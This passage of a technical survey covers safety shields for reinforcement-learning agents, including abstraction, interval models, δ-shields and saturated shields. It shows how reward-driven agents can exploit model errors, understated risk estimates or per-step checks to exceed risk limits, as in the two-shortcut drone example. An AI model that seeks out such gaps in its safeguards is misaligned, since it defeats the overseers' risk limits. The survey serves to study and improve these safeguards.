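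*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that a much weaker condition can preserve return. Hutter maps whole histories to abstract states and allows any weighting of the histories merged into each state. Q*(h, a) is the best expected return after history h and action a. By Theorem 7, if merged histories differ in Q* by at most ε for every action, the policy computed on the abstract model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in return. This holds even if the merged histories have completely different transition probabilities.

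Such an abstraction may be useless for safety. In one of Hutter's examples, two merged states have the same value, but the probability that the system stays in their shared abstract state for another step is one half from the first and zero from the second. A rule against spending two steps in a row in that abstract state would therefore be broken half the time from the first and never from the second. The theorem would cover the rule only if the reward consisted of a penalty for violations. ε would then have to be at least as large as the difference in risk between the merged states, and for wet and dry ground that difference is what a safety rule needs to take into account.

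Hutter also shows how the weights arise in practice. If the designer estimates the abstract model by counting what happens while the agent follows some policy, under mild conditions the estimates converge to an average weighted by how often that policy visits each concrete state (Theorem 12). In his example, these weights reverse the ranking of two actions. An agent that cares only about its next reward should choose action α over β in both of two concrete states. If the agent always chooses α, the system settles in the state with lower rewards, and the average reward is 1/6 per step. If it always chooses β, the system spends half its time in each state, and the average reward is 1/4. An abstraction that merges the two states therefore makes β look better, because it compares the actions under different mixtures of states.

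Taking the weights from a policy can help when the goal is return. In *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, Van Roy (2006) identifies benefits from using the invariant distribution of a suitable policy, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state. A model that is accurate in the states one good policy visits may be enough for planning, but a safety guarantee has to hold for every compliant policy, including those that mostly visit other states.

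Starre and colleagues examine learning when merged states agree only approximately. They show that abstraction can make successive observations dependent. In their example, abstract state A contains two concrete states, which lead to abstract state B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The system starts in the first of them. After a visit to B it returns to the same concrete state, and otherwise it returns to the other. The first two departures from A both lead to B with probability 0.36. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. Standard accuracy guarantees for learned models assume independent samples, so they don't apply here. Proposition 1 uses an inequality that holds despite this dependence.

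Their main theorem applies the result to R-MAX, a learning algorithm that explores by treating unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding. Let η be the largest difference between merged states in the probability of reaching any one abstract state. If merged states have equal rewards, k is the number of abstract states and the planning horizon is T steps, then the abstraction adds at most

(3/2) · T(T − 1) · η · k

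to the loss in return. The bound is informative when η is tiny. For wet and dry ground, η is 0.199, and with two abstract states and ten steps the bound is about 54. Since Starre and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the total over ten steps cannot exceed 10, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing. Even a small bound would limit only the loss in return, and would leave open how often the robot slips.

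### Worst-case intervals

Designers can remove the dependence on the policy by recording a range of probabilities instead of an average. For the bend, the range runs from 0.1% to 20%. The average lies inside this range for any share of wet trips, so the range stays correct if the policy changes. The shield then assumes the worst value in the range.

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build shields this way with an interval MDP, which is a robust MDP whose sets of distributions come from a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. For cells C and C′ and action a, the bounds satisfy

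lower bound ≤ Pr(C′ | s, a) ≤ upper bound, for every concrete state s in C

Reed and Lahijanian also widen the bounds to allow for errors in the learned dynamics model. The shield removes actions until the probability of a violation stays below a limit for every remaining policy and every distribution within the bounds. They prove that this limit also holds for the concrete system.

The shield also blocks many actions that are usually safe. With a limit of 1%, it blocks the bend even on dry days, when the risk is only 0.1%. If the bend is the only way to the customers, the robot never delivers anything. Dividing the robot's position into smaller cells would not narrow the range, because the ground in even the smallest cell may be wet or dry. If the abstract state included whether the ground is wet, the shield could allow the bend on dry ground and block it on wet ground, but this would require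 a sensor and up to twice as many states.

Reed and Lahijanian's satellite experiment gives an idea of how limited the guarantees can be in a realistic system. The satellite must keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn the craft by spinning, below a maximum speed. The simulator has thousands of variables. The abstraction keeps six, including battery power and wheel speed, and divides them into 51,450 abstract states. When the rule was to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps, with a 5% limit on the risk of violation, the method guaranteed safety in 59.6% of the abstract states. In another 20.4%, it could not verify any action, and in such states the shield uses the action with the lowest computed risk. When the rule was to stay safe forever, the method found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the choice of variables is to blame, because the abstraction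 includes the wheels' speed but not their direction. If so, the satellite has the same problem as the bouncing ball when it is described by energy and position.

Reed and Lahijanian also ran 1,000 simulated satellites for ten orbits each. Every satellite failed without the shield and survived with it. This is encouraging but weak evidence about reward-seeking agents, because the satellites chose their actions at random. Random actions do not steer a satellite towards states where the six variables predict its behaviour badly. The proof does not remove this worry, because it assumes that the next values of the six variables depend only on their present values, the action and bounded noise. Its intervals therefore cover variation within a cell but not the influence of an omitted variable, such as the direction of the wheels. Reed and Lahijanian call for more evidence on how such shields interact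 with learned policies.

### What probabilistic shields leave out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) computes its shield on a "safety-relevant quotient", a smaller MDP that merges states differing only in ways thought irrelevant to safety. The agent moves through corridors, for example in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, and collects tokens for reward while adversaries such as the ghosts move through the same corridors. Each token is either present or gone, so a full model has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations for n tokens. The quotient keeps the positions of the agent and the adversaries and whose turn it is, but leaves out the tokens. In the paper's experiments, it was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

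The tokens can be left out of the model as long as they don't affect how anyone moves. But Jansen and colleagues also describe a factory where a token marks a machine that needs inspection and the adversaries are vehicles carrying parts. If drivers avoid a corridor with a broken machine, the tokens affect the traffic, and a quotient without them has the wrong collision probabilities.

Jansen and colleagues also simplify the adversaries' behaviour. In small training arenas, they count how often an adversary takes each corridor while the agent is in a given zone, such as "near and to the north", and turn the counts into probabilities. This assumes that an adversary behaves similarly wherever the agent is within the zone. If it doesn't, the probabilities are averages weighted by where the agent happened to be during training. For example, a ghost might attack when the agent is two cells away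 but wander when it is five cells away, even though both distances count as "near". A reward that draws the agent closer to the ghost would then raise the true risk without changing the shield's estimate.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their results depends on the quality of the model. They collect data until more would not significantly change the estimated behaviour. That test can detect a shortage of data, but not whether the estimate averages over the wrong mixture of positions. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, accept that the mixture will change and keep re-estimating their model of road traffic while the shield is running.

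## Abstract models estimated from samples

A designer can choose the right abstract variables and still get the transitions wrong. Few real systems come with a complete list of transitions and their probabilities, so designers usually estimate both from simulations or recorded runs. A finite sample can miss a transition or give it the wrong probability, and either error can make the shield allow an unsafe action.

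### Simulating a grid of points

The covering condition requires the abstract model to include every transition that any state in a cell can make. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball, no algorithm can compute these transitions exactly in every case. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) approximate them by simulation. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, which makes n² points for a ball described by its height and velocity. They simulate from each point for the 0.1 seconds until the agent's next decision. The model has a transition from C to C′ exactly when at least one simulation from C ends in C′. The ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, and for such random effects they either sample several values or use the worst one.

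Every transition the method finds is real, but it may miss others. Suppose an open valve raises the level of the water tank by 1.3 litres a second, and the designer samples the cell for 93 litres at 93.2 and 93.6. The simulations end at 94.5 and 94.9, so the model's only transition leads to the cell for 94. But if the tank starts at 93.7 litres or above, it ends up in the cell for 95. The abstraction omits the fraction of a litre, but the agent may observe it. If a fuller tank earns more reward, the agent has a reason to open the valve at 93.9 litres, where the model is wrong, rather than at 93.1.

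To test their models, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball, applied a random action to each, and checked whether the model contained the resulting transition. With cells at most 1 unit wide and three points per dimension, the model contained more than 99% of the transitions. Adding points improved the accuracy more than shrinking the cells did. But the agent makes 1,200 decisions in a two-minute run, so at an error rate of 1%, the model would lack about a dozen transitions per run.

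Most missing transitions do no harm, because they lead to cells that are also in the winning region. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the shields themselves over a million runs, with an agent that chose its actions at random. For comparison, they built shields with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the ball can reach.

| Cell width | How the transitions were found | Time | Result |
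|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | No safe strategy from the start |
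| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

At a cell width of 0.01, sampling took 19 minutes and JuliaReach took 41 hours, and the two shields largely agreed. JuliaReach needed the finer time step because its sets of reachable states otherwise grew so large that the starting state counted as unsafe. With cells 0.02 wide, it could not establish that a safe strategy existed. The equations for the ball's flight are linear, which suits JuliaReach, and Brorholt and colleagues expect the exact approach to be even slower on nonlinear systems. Only the 41-hour shield comes with a proof, while the others have passed many tests with one kind of agent.

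Their results for a voltage converter show that a shield can pass such tests even when its model is certainly incomplete. The converter turns 10 volts into 15, and its output must stay within half a volt of the target. With cells 0.05 wide and two points per dimension, the method produced a shield, and no violation occurred in the tests. With three or four points, it found no safe strategy from the starting state. The extra transitions found with more points are real, so the complete abstract model has no safe strategy either. The two-point shield exists only because its model lacks some of those transitions. Perhaps they matter only in abstract runs that the real converter cannot produce, or perhaps the random agent never reached the states where they matter.

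### Why accurate estimates can still give an unsafe shield

Estimated probabilities cause a further problem, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose a drone can take any of ten routes, each with a 2% risk of collision, and the shield allows a route if its estimated risk is at most 1%. It should block all ten. The designer estimates each risk from 100 simulated flights, so the shield allows any route with at most one collision. A route with a true risk of 2% passes this check about 40% of the time. The shield therefore allows about four of the ten routes on average, and it has a more than 99% chance of allowing at least one.

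The routes the safety constraint allows are those whose risk the data understate. If one of them earns a high reward, the agent will fly it constantly.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by replacing each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. Suppose that k of N samples of an action led to a particular next state. The upper end of the interval is the largest probability at which a count of k or fewer would still have a chance of at least τ/2, where τ is the accepted chance of error. The lower end is the smallest probability at which a count of k or more would have that chance. The interval contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − τ. If the transition never occurred in the sample, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

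1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

With N = 100 and τ = 0.05, even a route with no collisions in 100 flights could still have a collision risk as high as 3.6%. The shield's limit is 1%, so it blocks all ten routes. A route would need about 370 flights without a collision to get below that limit.

All of the shield's intervals have to be right. If there are ψ possible transitions and each interval has at most a τ chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most ψτ. A model with 1,000 states and two actions has up to 2 million transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% requires τ = 0.000000025. At that τ, the interval for a transition that has not appeared in 100 samples extends up to 16.6%. After 10,000 samples without the transition, it extends up to 0.18%.

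In return, the confidence level applies to all policies at once. Every compliant policy meets the specification if the true probabilities of the abstract model lie in the learned sets (Theorem 3 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues). This condition depends on the data, not on the policy, so the designer can change the reward afterwards without drawing new samples. A true abstract model must exist, which rules out probabilities that are averages over an omitted variable and shift with the policy. There is still up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and some interval is wrong, in which case the theorem does not limit how often a trained agent might use the affected transition.

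### Transitions that never appear in the data

The upper end of the interval for an unseen transition stays above zero however many samples the designer draws. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the data alone therefore cannot prove that a transition is impossible. This matters because small risks accumulate over many steps. If the model has to allow a 0.18% chance of a collision at every step, the adversary in the abstract game can cause a collision within 1,000 steps with a probability of about 84%. A rule that must hold over a long run would then have no useful shield.

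They consider two extra assumptions that solve this. The first is that the designer already knows the model's graph, meaning which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Knowledge of the physics may justify this, for example if a drone cannot fly more than one cell per step.

The second assumption is that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. Suppose p_min is 10%, and the data show two next states whose probability intervals have lower bounds of 50% and 42%. These bounds add up to 92%, which leaves at most 8% for all other transitions. A third transition would need at least 10%, so the designer can exclude it at the stated confidence. This conclusion depends on the choice of p_min. A rotor that fails once in 10,000 steps would violate the 10% assumption, and the method could then treat the failure as impossible.

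### Interval shields in experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields: one computed from the true probabilities, one from point estimates, and two from intervals, one with a known graph and one without. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator, built each shield, and trained an agent under it. The interval models had an overall confidence of 95%.

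The tasks came from three families, each with two variants, and in several of them the reward depended on something the shield's abstraction omitted:

- In one version of media streaming, the agent refills a buffer of data packets slowly or quickly and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. Refilling quickly tends to raise a danger level, which must stay at 20 or below with a required probability. The shield's model contains the danger level and the time but not the buffer, which cuts 44,440 states to 2,222.
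- In a 15-by-15 gridworld, the agent collects reward in coloured regions and must avoid bombs, and 10% of its moves slip. In the second variant it may touch a bomb, but must then reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more.
- In *Pac-Man*, here with a single ghost, the model has 4,624 states and, like that of Jansen and colleagues, leaves out the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ combinations.

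With small and moderate samples, the shields based on point estimates frequently missed the required safety level, often while the agent earned a high reward. The interval shields met the required level throughout, but with small samples they were much safer than necessary and the agents earned less. In the version of *Pac-Man* where moves could slip, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide for any shield to satisfy the specification. As the samples grew, rewards approached those earned under the shield that used the true probabilities.

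Each safety figure in the evaluation comes from only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. In the ordinary version of *Pac-Man*, where the limit is a 5% risk, an agent that met the ghost in 10% of episodes would still complete 15 without a violation about one time in five. The experiments are reasonable evidence against point estimates, which failed often enough for the failures to appear in so small a sample. The theorem gives much stronger support than the experiments to the claim that interval shields keep the risk below the limit.

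### Learning the model before deployment

A simulator that can start from any state makes sampling easy, but many designers have only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Reed and Lahijanian build their interval models from such a dataset, collected before deployment. For the satellite, they used 125,000 simulated transitions for each of its 35 modes of operation. They transform the inputs with a neural network, then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state with a margin of error. This margin widens their transition bounds.

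The guarantee applies from the first step of deployment, but only if the true dynamics are smooth enough. The designer must supply a bound on a norm that measures how irregular the unknown dynamics are. If the real system changes more sharply than the bound permits, as in a sudden loss of grip, the safety margins may be too narrow there. The data can't fully rule this out, because a sharp change may fall between the sampled points.

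Reed and Lahijanian state the theorem for policies that choose the same action everywhere in a cell, but a trained agent may choose different actions at different states in the same cell. The budget argument of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggests that the guarantee extends to such agents, because the intervals cover every concrete state in the cell.

Researchers built a model of a system with two continuous variables from 1,000 transitions per mode. The shielded policies never broke the rule in a million simulations of 1,000 steps each.

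### Learning the model while the agent acts

Without a dataset, the shield has to be built from the agent's own experience, including its accidents. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build an automaton from the runs so far and regularly recompute the shield during training. The automaton starts as a tree in which every recorded sequence of moves has its own branch. The RPNI algorithm then merges points whose recorded continuations do not contradict each other. After a crash on one branch, the shield can therefore block the same action in situations that look similar.

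With little data, almost any two points look similar, so the standard algorithm would merge too many points and block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues merge two points only if the data contain a long enough sequence of moves that continues from both. They also treat any action as safe if the agent has not yet tried it in a given state, since otherwise the agent could never explore. The shield therefore blocks nothing where the model has no information, much as in the paradise state of Alshiekh and colleagues.

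In Theorem 13, Waga and colleagues state that the shield enforces the rule once the learned automaton covers the real system. They argue that this eventually happens if the agent tries every available action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The system must also respond deterministically to the combined moves of the agent and its environment. Until the automaton covers the system, the agent can still have a first accident of each kind.

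In Waga and colleagues' experiments, dynamic shielding led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven tasks. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a small gridworld with a second robot moving at random, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The controllers trained with the shield in the gridworld were also slightly worse, with 73% of their test episodes safe, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging blocked some useful exploration.

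Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume the graph is known and learn the probabilities during training. By default, they recompute the probability intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest. On 5% of steps, the agent also picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, because a cautious shield might otherwise keep it out of harmless regions forever. Some of their intervals contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, but because of these exceptions the shield as a whole does not guarantee any limit on violations.

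The risk of the final policies was calculated exactly and averaged over 100 training runs. With the default settings, the average was between 0% and 4.5% in four of the five environments. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, it was 8.3%.

Their explanation for the aircraft is that the reward leads the agent to visit high-reward states more often, so the shield has more data about those states and their intervals are narrower. Less familiar states have wider intervals and look riskier, even if they are safer. Suppose a high-reward route has a true risk of 8% and the agent has flown it 10,000 times. The worst case consistent with the data is then below 9%. If another route has a true risk of 2% but the agent has flown it only 20 times, without an accident, its worst case is still almost 17%. Neither route meets the 5% limit, so the shield falls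 back on the one with the lower worst case, which is the high-reward route, and from then on steers the agent away from the safer one.

Here the reward has shifted where the agent collects data, and the fallback rule treats a lack of data as risk. The agent has found no error in the intervals, which may all be correct. Updating the shield more often made the aircraft less safe, with a final risk of 12.9% for updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% for updates every 2,000. The same explanation would fit this result, since an early update relies on fewer observations and may commit the agent to a poor route sooner.

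### Do trained agents seek out the errors?

The strongest evidence that optimisation and estimation errors interact comes from learned safety critics. These are functions, usually neural networks, that predict how much cost a policy will incur from a given state, where cost measures unsafe behaviour separately from reward. Methods that use a safety critic often have no explicit abstract model, but the critic similarly determines which actions count as safe.

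Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared critics' predictions with the actual average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They did this for two established training methods, and in both the critics consistently predicted too little cost. The cause is the one at work in the example of the ten routes. When a policy violates its cost limit, training moves it towards actions with low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only by mistake. For predictions Q with random errors e that average zero,

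E[ min over a of (Q(s, a) + e(a)) ] ≤ min over a of Q(s, a)

When an abstract model is estimated from samples, dangerous states can look safe, and the agent will enter them if the reward is high. Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add extra predicted cost to states that resemble them. This substantially reduced violations in their experiments.

Errors of this kind are more serious in a safety critic than in a reward prediction. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a reward prediction only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost prediction is compared with a fixed limit. Its method trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their spread, which narrows the choice of policies.

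*ProSh* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any reward. Let d be the permitted cost, Δ the largest error of the critic over all states and actions, and γ the discount factor for costs. If the starting budget is at most d + 2Δ, every policy under the shield has an expected cost of at most

d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is d + 1.02. If each violation counts as 1, an error of 0.01 loosens the guarantee by slightly more than one violation. Δ is the maximum error over all states, including those where nobody has checked the critic.

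These findings do not establish that trained agents encounter model errors more often than random ones. Gao and colleagues measured the critics under the policies being trained, with no random policy for comparison. A direct test would run a trained agent and a random agent under the same shield and count how often each makes a transition missing from the model. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison.

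In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested their shield with a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely most of the time and would then challenge the shield less. That is plausible if the reward discourages the states near the edge of the winning region. But the bouncing-ball agent is penalised for every hit. An agent choosing at random would try to hit the ball about 600 times in two minutes, while a near-optimal strategy does so about 48 times. The extra hits tend to keep the ball moving fast, so here the random agent may well be the easier test for the shield.

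## Risk limits checked one step at a time

Most of the shields in the last two sections failed because their models were wrong. If the rule accepts some risk, a shield can fail even when its model is exactly right. Suppose a drone may crash on at most 1% of its flights, and the shield blocks any action whose own crash risk is above 1%. A flight of 100 steps with a 1% risk at each step passes every check, and it ends in a crash with probability

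1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Dividing the 1% evenly over the flight would allow about 0.01% per step. That would keep the total within the limit, but it would also block a drone that takes a single 0.5% risk and no others, even though its total is half the limit.

### The δ-shield

Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shield, the δ-shield, judges actions one at a time. Write val(s, a) for the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a exactly when

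δ · val(s, a) ≤ min over b of val(s, b)

With δ = 1, the test allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues made the test relative to the safest action because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold could block them all.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use a small MDP to show that this test doesn't limit the total risk. The MDP can be read as a three-leg drone flight. On each of the first two legs, the drone chooses between a shortcut with a 10% crash risk and a detour with none. The last leg has a 10% crash risk whatever the drone does. The rule allows a 20% risk for the whole flight.

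| Choices on the first two legs | Risk for the whole flight |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One shortcut, one detour | 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 27.1% |

On each of these legs, val is 19% for the shortcut and 10% for the detour. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut on both legs because 0.5 × 19% = 9.5%, which is below 10%. A drone under this shield can therefore reach a risk of 27.1%. Raising δ above 10/19 (about 0.53) blocks both shortcuts, so no value of δ limits the drone to one.

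The reward determines how the drone uses its two allowances. If it earns more for arriving early, it will learn to take both shortcuts and break the limit. If it earns more for flying over quiet areas, and the detours happen to be quieter, its risk stays at 10%. The shield and the model are the same in both cases, and the model is correct.

The error arises because val is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the rule with high probability. They consider judging each action by the worst that could follow it, but point out that the shield might then block every action. In the drone example, this happens if the limit is 15%. After a detour on the first leg, the worst continuation has a 19% risk, so the shield would block even the detour, although two detours carry a risk of only 10%.

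Könighofer and colleagues discuss the same choice using an MDP in which a policy meets the limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. They prefer a shield that allows the action whenever the safest continuation would still meet the limit, though they concede that a policy may then take it at every step and violate the specification. One reason for their preference is that a shield that counts past risks blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. A drone that survives the first shortcut is in the same position as one that took the detour, but the rule limits the risk of the whole flight. Over 1,000 flights with both shortcuts, the operator should expect 271 crashes, while the rule allows 200.

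The *Pac-Man* experiments of Jansen and colleagues show that a series of short-term checks may achieve little over a whole game. Their shield looked ten steps ahead, and a game ended when the agent collected every token or met a ghost. During training, the shielded agent won 84% of games against one ghost, 40% against two, 7% against three and almost none against four. They explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. The shield did help, since the agent won at most 4% of games in any maze without it.

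The shield in those experiments also depended on the reward. If the agent stops making progress on its task, the software lowers δ and allows riskier actions until progress resumes. The proof that a sound abstraction is safe under any reward assumes that the list of allowed actions doesn't depend on the reward, but here the list changes when the agent earns too little.

### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

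An ideal shield would make every policy meet the limit and never interfere with a policy that already does. The winning-region shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield does both. The theorem covers shields that know the MDP exactly and remember the whole run, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its past actions.

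The proof uses an MDP whose only random event sends the agent to a left or right room with equal probability. In each room, one action is safe and the other always causes a violation. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one room has a 50% risk of violation, which meets the limit of 50%, but taking it in both rooms raises the risk to 100%.

Suppose a shield had both properties, and consider its response when the policy that is fatal in both rooms arrives in the left one.

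- If the shield replaces the fatal action, it must also replace it for the policy that is fatal only in the left room. Up to this point the two policies have behaved identically, so the shield can't tell them apart. It has interfered with a policy that meets the limit.
- If the shield lets the fatal action through, it must replace the fatal action in the right room, or the total risk would be 100%. But then it also replaces it for the policy that is fatal only in the right room, and that policy meets the limit too.

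Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties. Adding a random first step adapts the example to a 10% limit. This step causes a violation with probability 5%, leads to the two rooms with probability 10%, and otherwise ends the run safely. The total risk is then 5% plus a tenth of the risk in the rooms, so the total is at most 10% exactly when the risk in the rooms is at most 50%.

A risk limit is difficult for a shield to enforce because the limit covers all the runs a policy could produce, and the shield has access only to the current one. In the left room, the shield would need information about what the policy would have done in the right room. When the limit is zero, the shield doesn't need this information, because a fatal action in either room breaks the limit by itself.

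### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

Heck and colleagues define two shields that fill this gap with opposite assumptions. Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s. For a choice d, which may be random, let Q_min(s, d) be the risk if the agent makes that choice and then acts as safely as possible, and Q_max(s, d) the risk if it then acts as dangerously as possible. With sₖ and dₖ for the state and choice at step k, and Pr(hₖ) for the probability that a run under these choices gets as far as that step in the same way, they define

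incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ))

incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ))

Both sums include the choices made so far and the one the agent now proposes. Incurred risk measures how far the policy has departed from the safest behaviour, and incurred safety measures how far it has departed from the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every run that didn't happen. It allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most p − V_min(s₀), where p is the risk limit and s₀ is the initial state. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those other runs, and allows a choice only if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − p. Both shields replace a blocked choice with the safest actions.

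The worked example by Heck and colleagues again corresponds to the three-leg flight with a 20% limit. On the first leg, the policy chooses the shortcut or the detour with equal probability.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Incurred risk of at most 20% − 10% = 10% | Incurred safety of at least 27.1% − 20% = 7.1% |
| Value for the coin toss | 14.5% − 10% = 4.5% | 27.1% − 23.05% = 4.05% |
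| Decision | Allows the toss | Replaces it with the detour |

The middle row explains the disagreement. After the toss, the total risk will be 14.5% if the drone takes the detour on the second leg and 23.05% if it takes the shortcut. On the first leg, the shield has no information about which route the drone will take on the second.

Both shields prevent the agent from taking two shortcuts in this example. Under the optimistic shield, a definite shortcut on the first leg carries a 9% risk. A second would add 0.9 × 9% = 8.1% and exceed the 10% allowance, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield blocks a shortcut on the first leg, but a detour there gives a safety of 8.1%, which is enough to permit a shortcut on the second. It therefore excludes taking the shortcut first and the detour second, although that policy's risk is only 19%.

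The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices in the current run are consistent with some such policy. In the example with two rooms, taking the fatal action in either room contributes 50% to the total risk. That is exactly the limit, so the shield permits the action in both rooms, and the total reaches 100%. The risk can exceed the limit by much more. With 100 equally likely rooms and a limit of 1%, taking the fatal action in any one room contributes 1%, so the shield allows it in all of them, and an agent whose reward favours the fatal action will break the rule on every run.

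The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit for every policy. In the two rooms, it does this by blocking the fatal action in both. The δ-shield has neither guarantee, even in these weakened forms. If the safest action has a risk of 10% and the limit is also 10%, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows another action with a risk of 20%, and taking that action once exceeds the limit. If the safest action has no risk, the same shield blocks an action with a risk of 1%, even if no policy could exceed the limit.

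### Saturated shields

Between the pessimistic shield and the impossible ideal lie what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields. A saturated shield makes every policy meet the limit and can't allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in the left room and another only in the right. There are also intermediate ones. For any q between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the fatal action with probability up to q on the left and up to 1 − q on the right, since

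½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield. They have no general algorithm for computing one, but they can build towards one from a log of the agent's choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then take the logged choices in order, each with the history that led to it, and calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the limit, they add the choice to the shield.

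The shield keeps to the limit at every stage, but which choices it allows depends on the order of the log. In the earlier example of red and blue parcels, the short route has a 10% crash risk, so the 5% limit lets the drone take it on only half its flights. Red parcels carry ten times the surcharge of blue ones. Suppose the shield can now see the colour. If the log begins with a red parcel on the short route, the shield allows that route for red parcels and afterwards rejects it for blue ones, and the drone can earn an average surcharge of 5.00. If the log begins with a blue parcel on the short route, the shield allows the route only for blue parcels, and the drone can earn an average of only 0.50. The crash risk is at most 5% in both cases. A reward that influences which choices the agent proposes first can therefore affect what the shield allows later, but it can't raise the total risk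 above the limit.

An online version needs no log. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, then approves it after the episode if the limit permits. The shield must wait until the episode ends because, if it could change during a run, a run that reached the left room could have the fatal action approved there, and so could a run that reached the right room. Each approval would look acceptable by itself, but together they would bring the risk back to 100%.

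Heck and colleagues also build memoryless shields, whose decision in a state doesn't depend on what happened before. They are easier to store and need fewer examples, because one decision covers every history that ends in the same state. The interval shields of Reed and Lahijanian similarly allow a set of actions for each abstract state, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues judge them sound but overly conservative. A memoryless shield can't let the drone take a shortcut on either leg of the flight while limiting it to one shortcut in total.

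### The same shield around three agents

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management task in which a device serves requests before its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery grids. They tested each model with three risk limits and three agents. One agent had learned to maximise the task reward without regard to safety, another had learned from a reward modified to favour safe choices, and the third acted at random.

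All four models have a policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield blocks every risky choice for any nonzero δ. The researchers therefore also tested an additive version, which compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio. According to their figures, it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. The table gives the probability of a violation within 50 steps for two of the models, under a 20% limit.

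| Model and agent | No shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, reward-maximising | 47.9% | 47.9% | 9.7% |
| Power management, cautious | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Power management, random | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.6% |
| Smaller drone grid, reward-maximising | 24.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Smaller drone grid, cautious | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Smaller drone grid, random | 96.2% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

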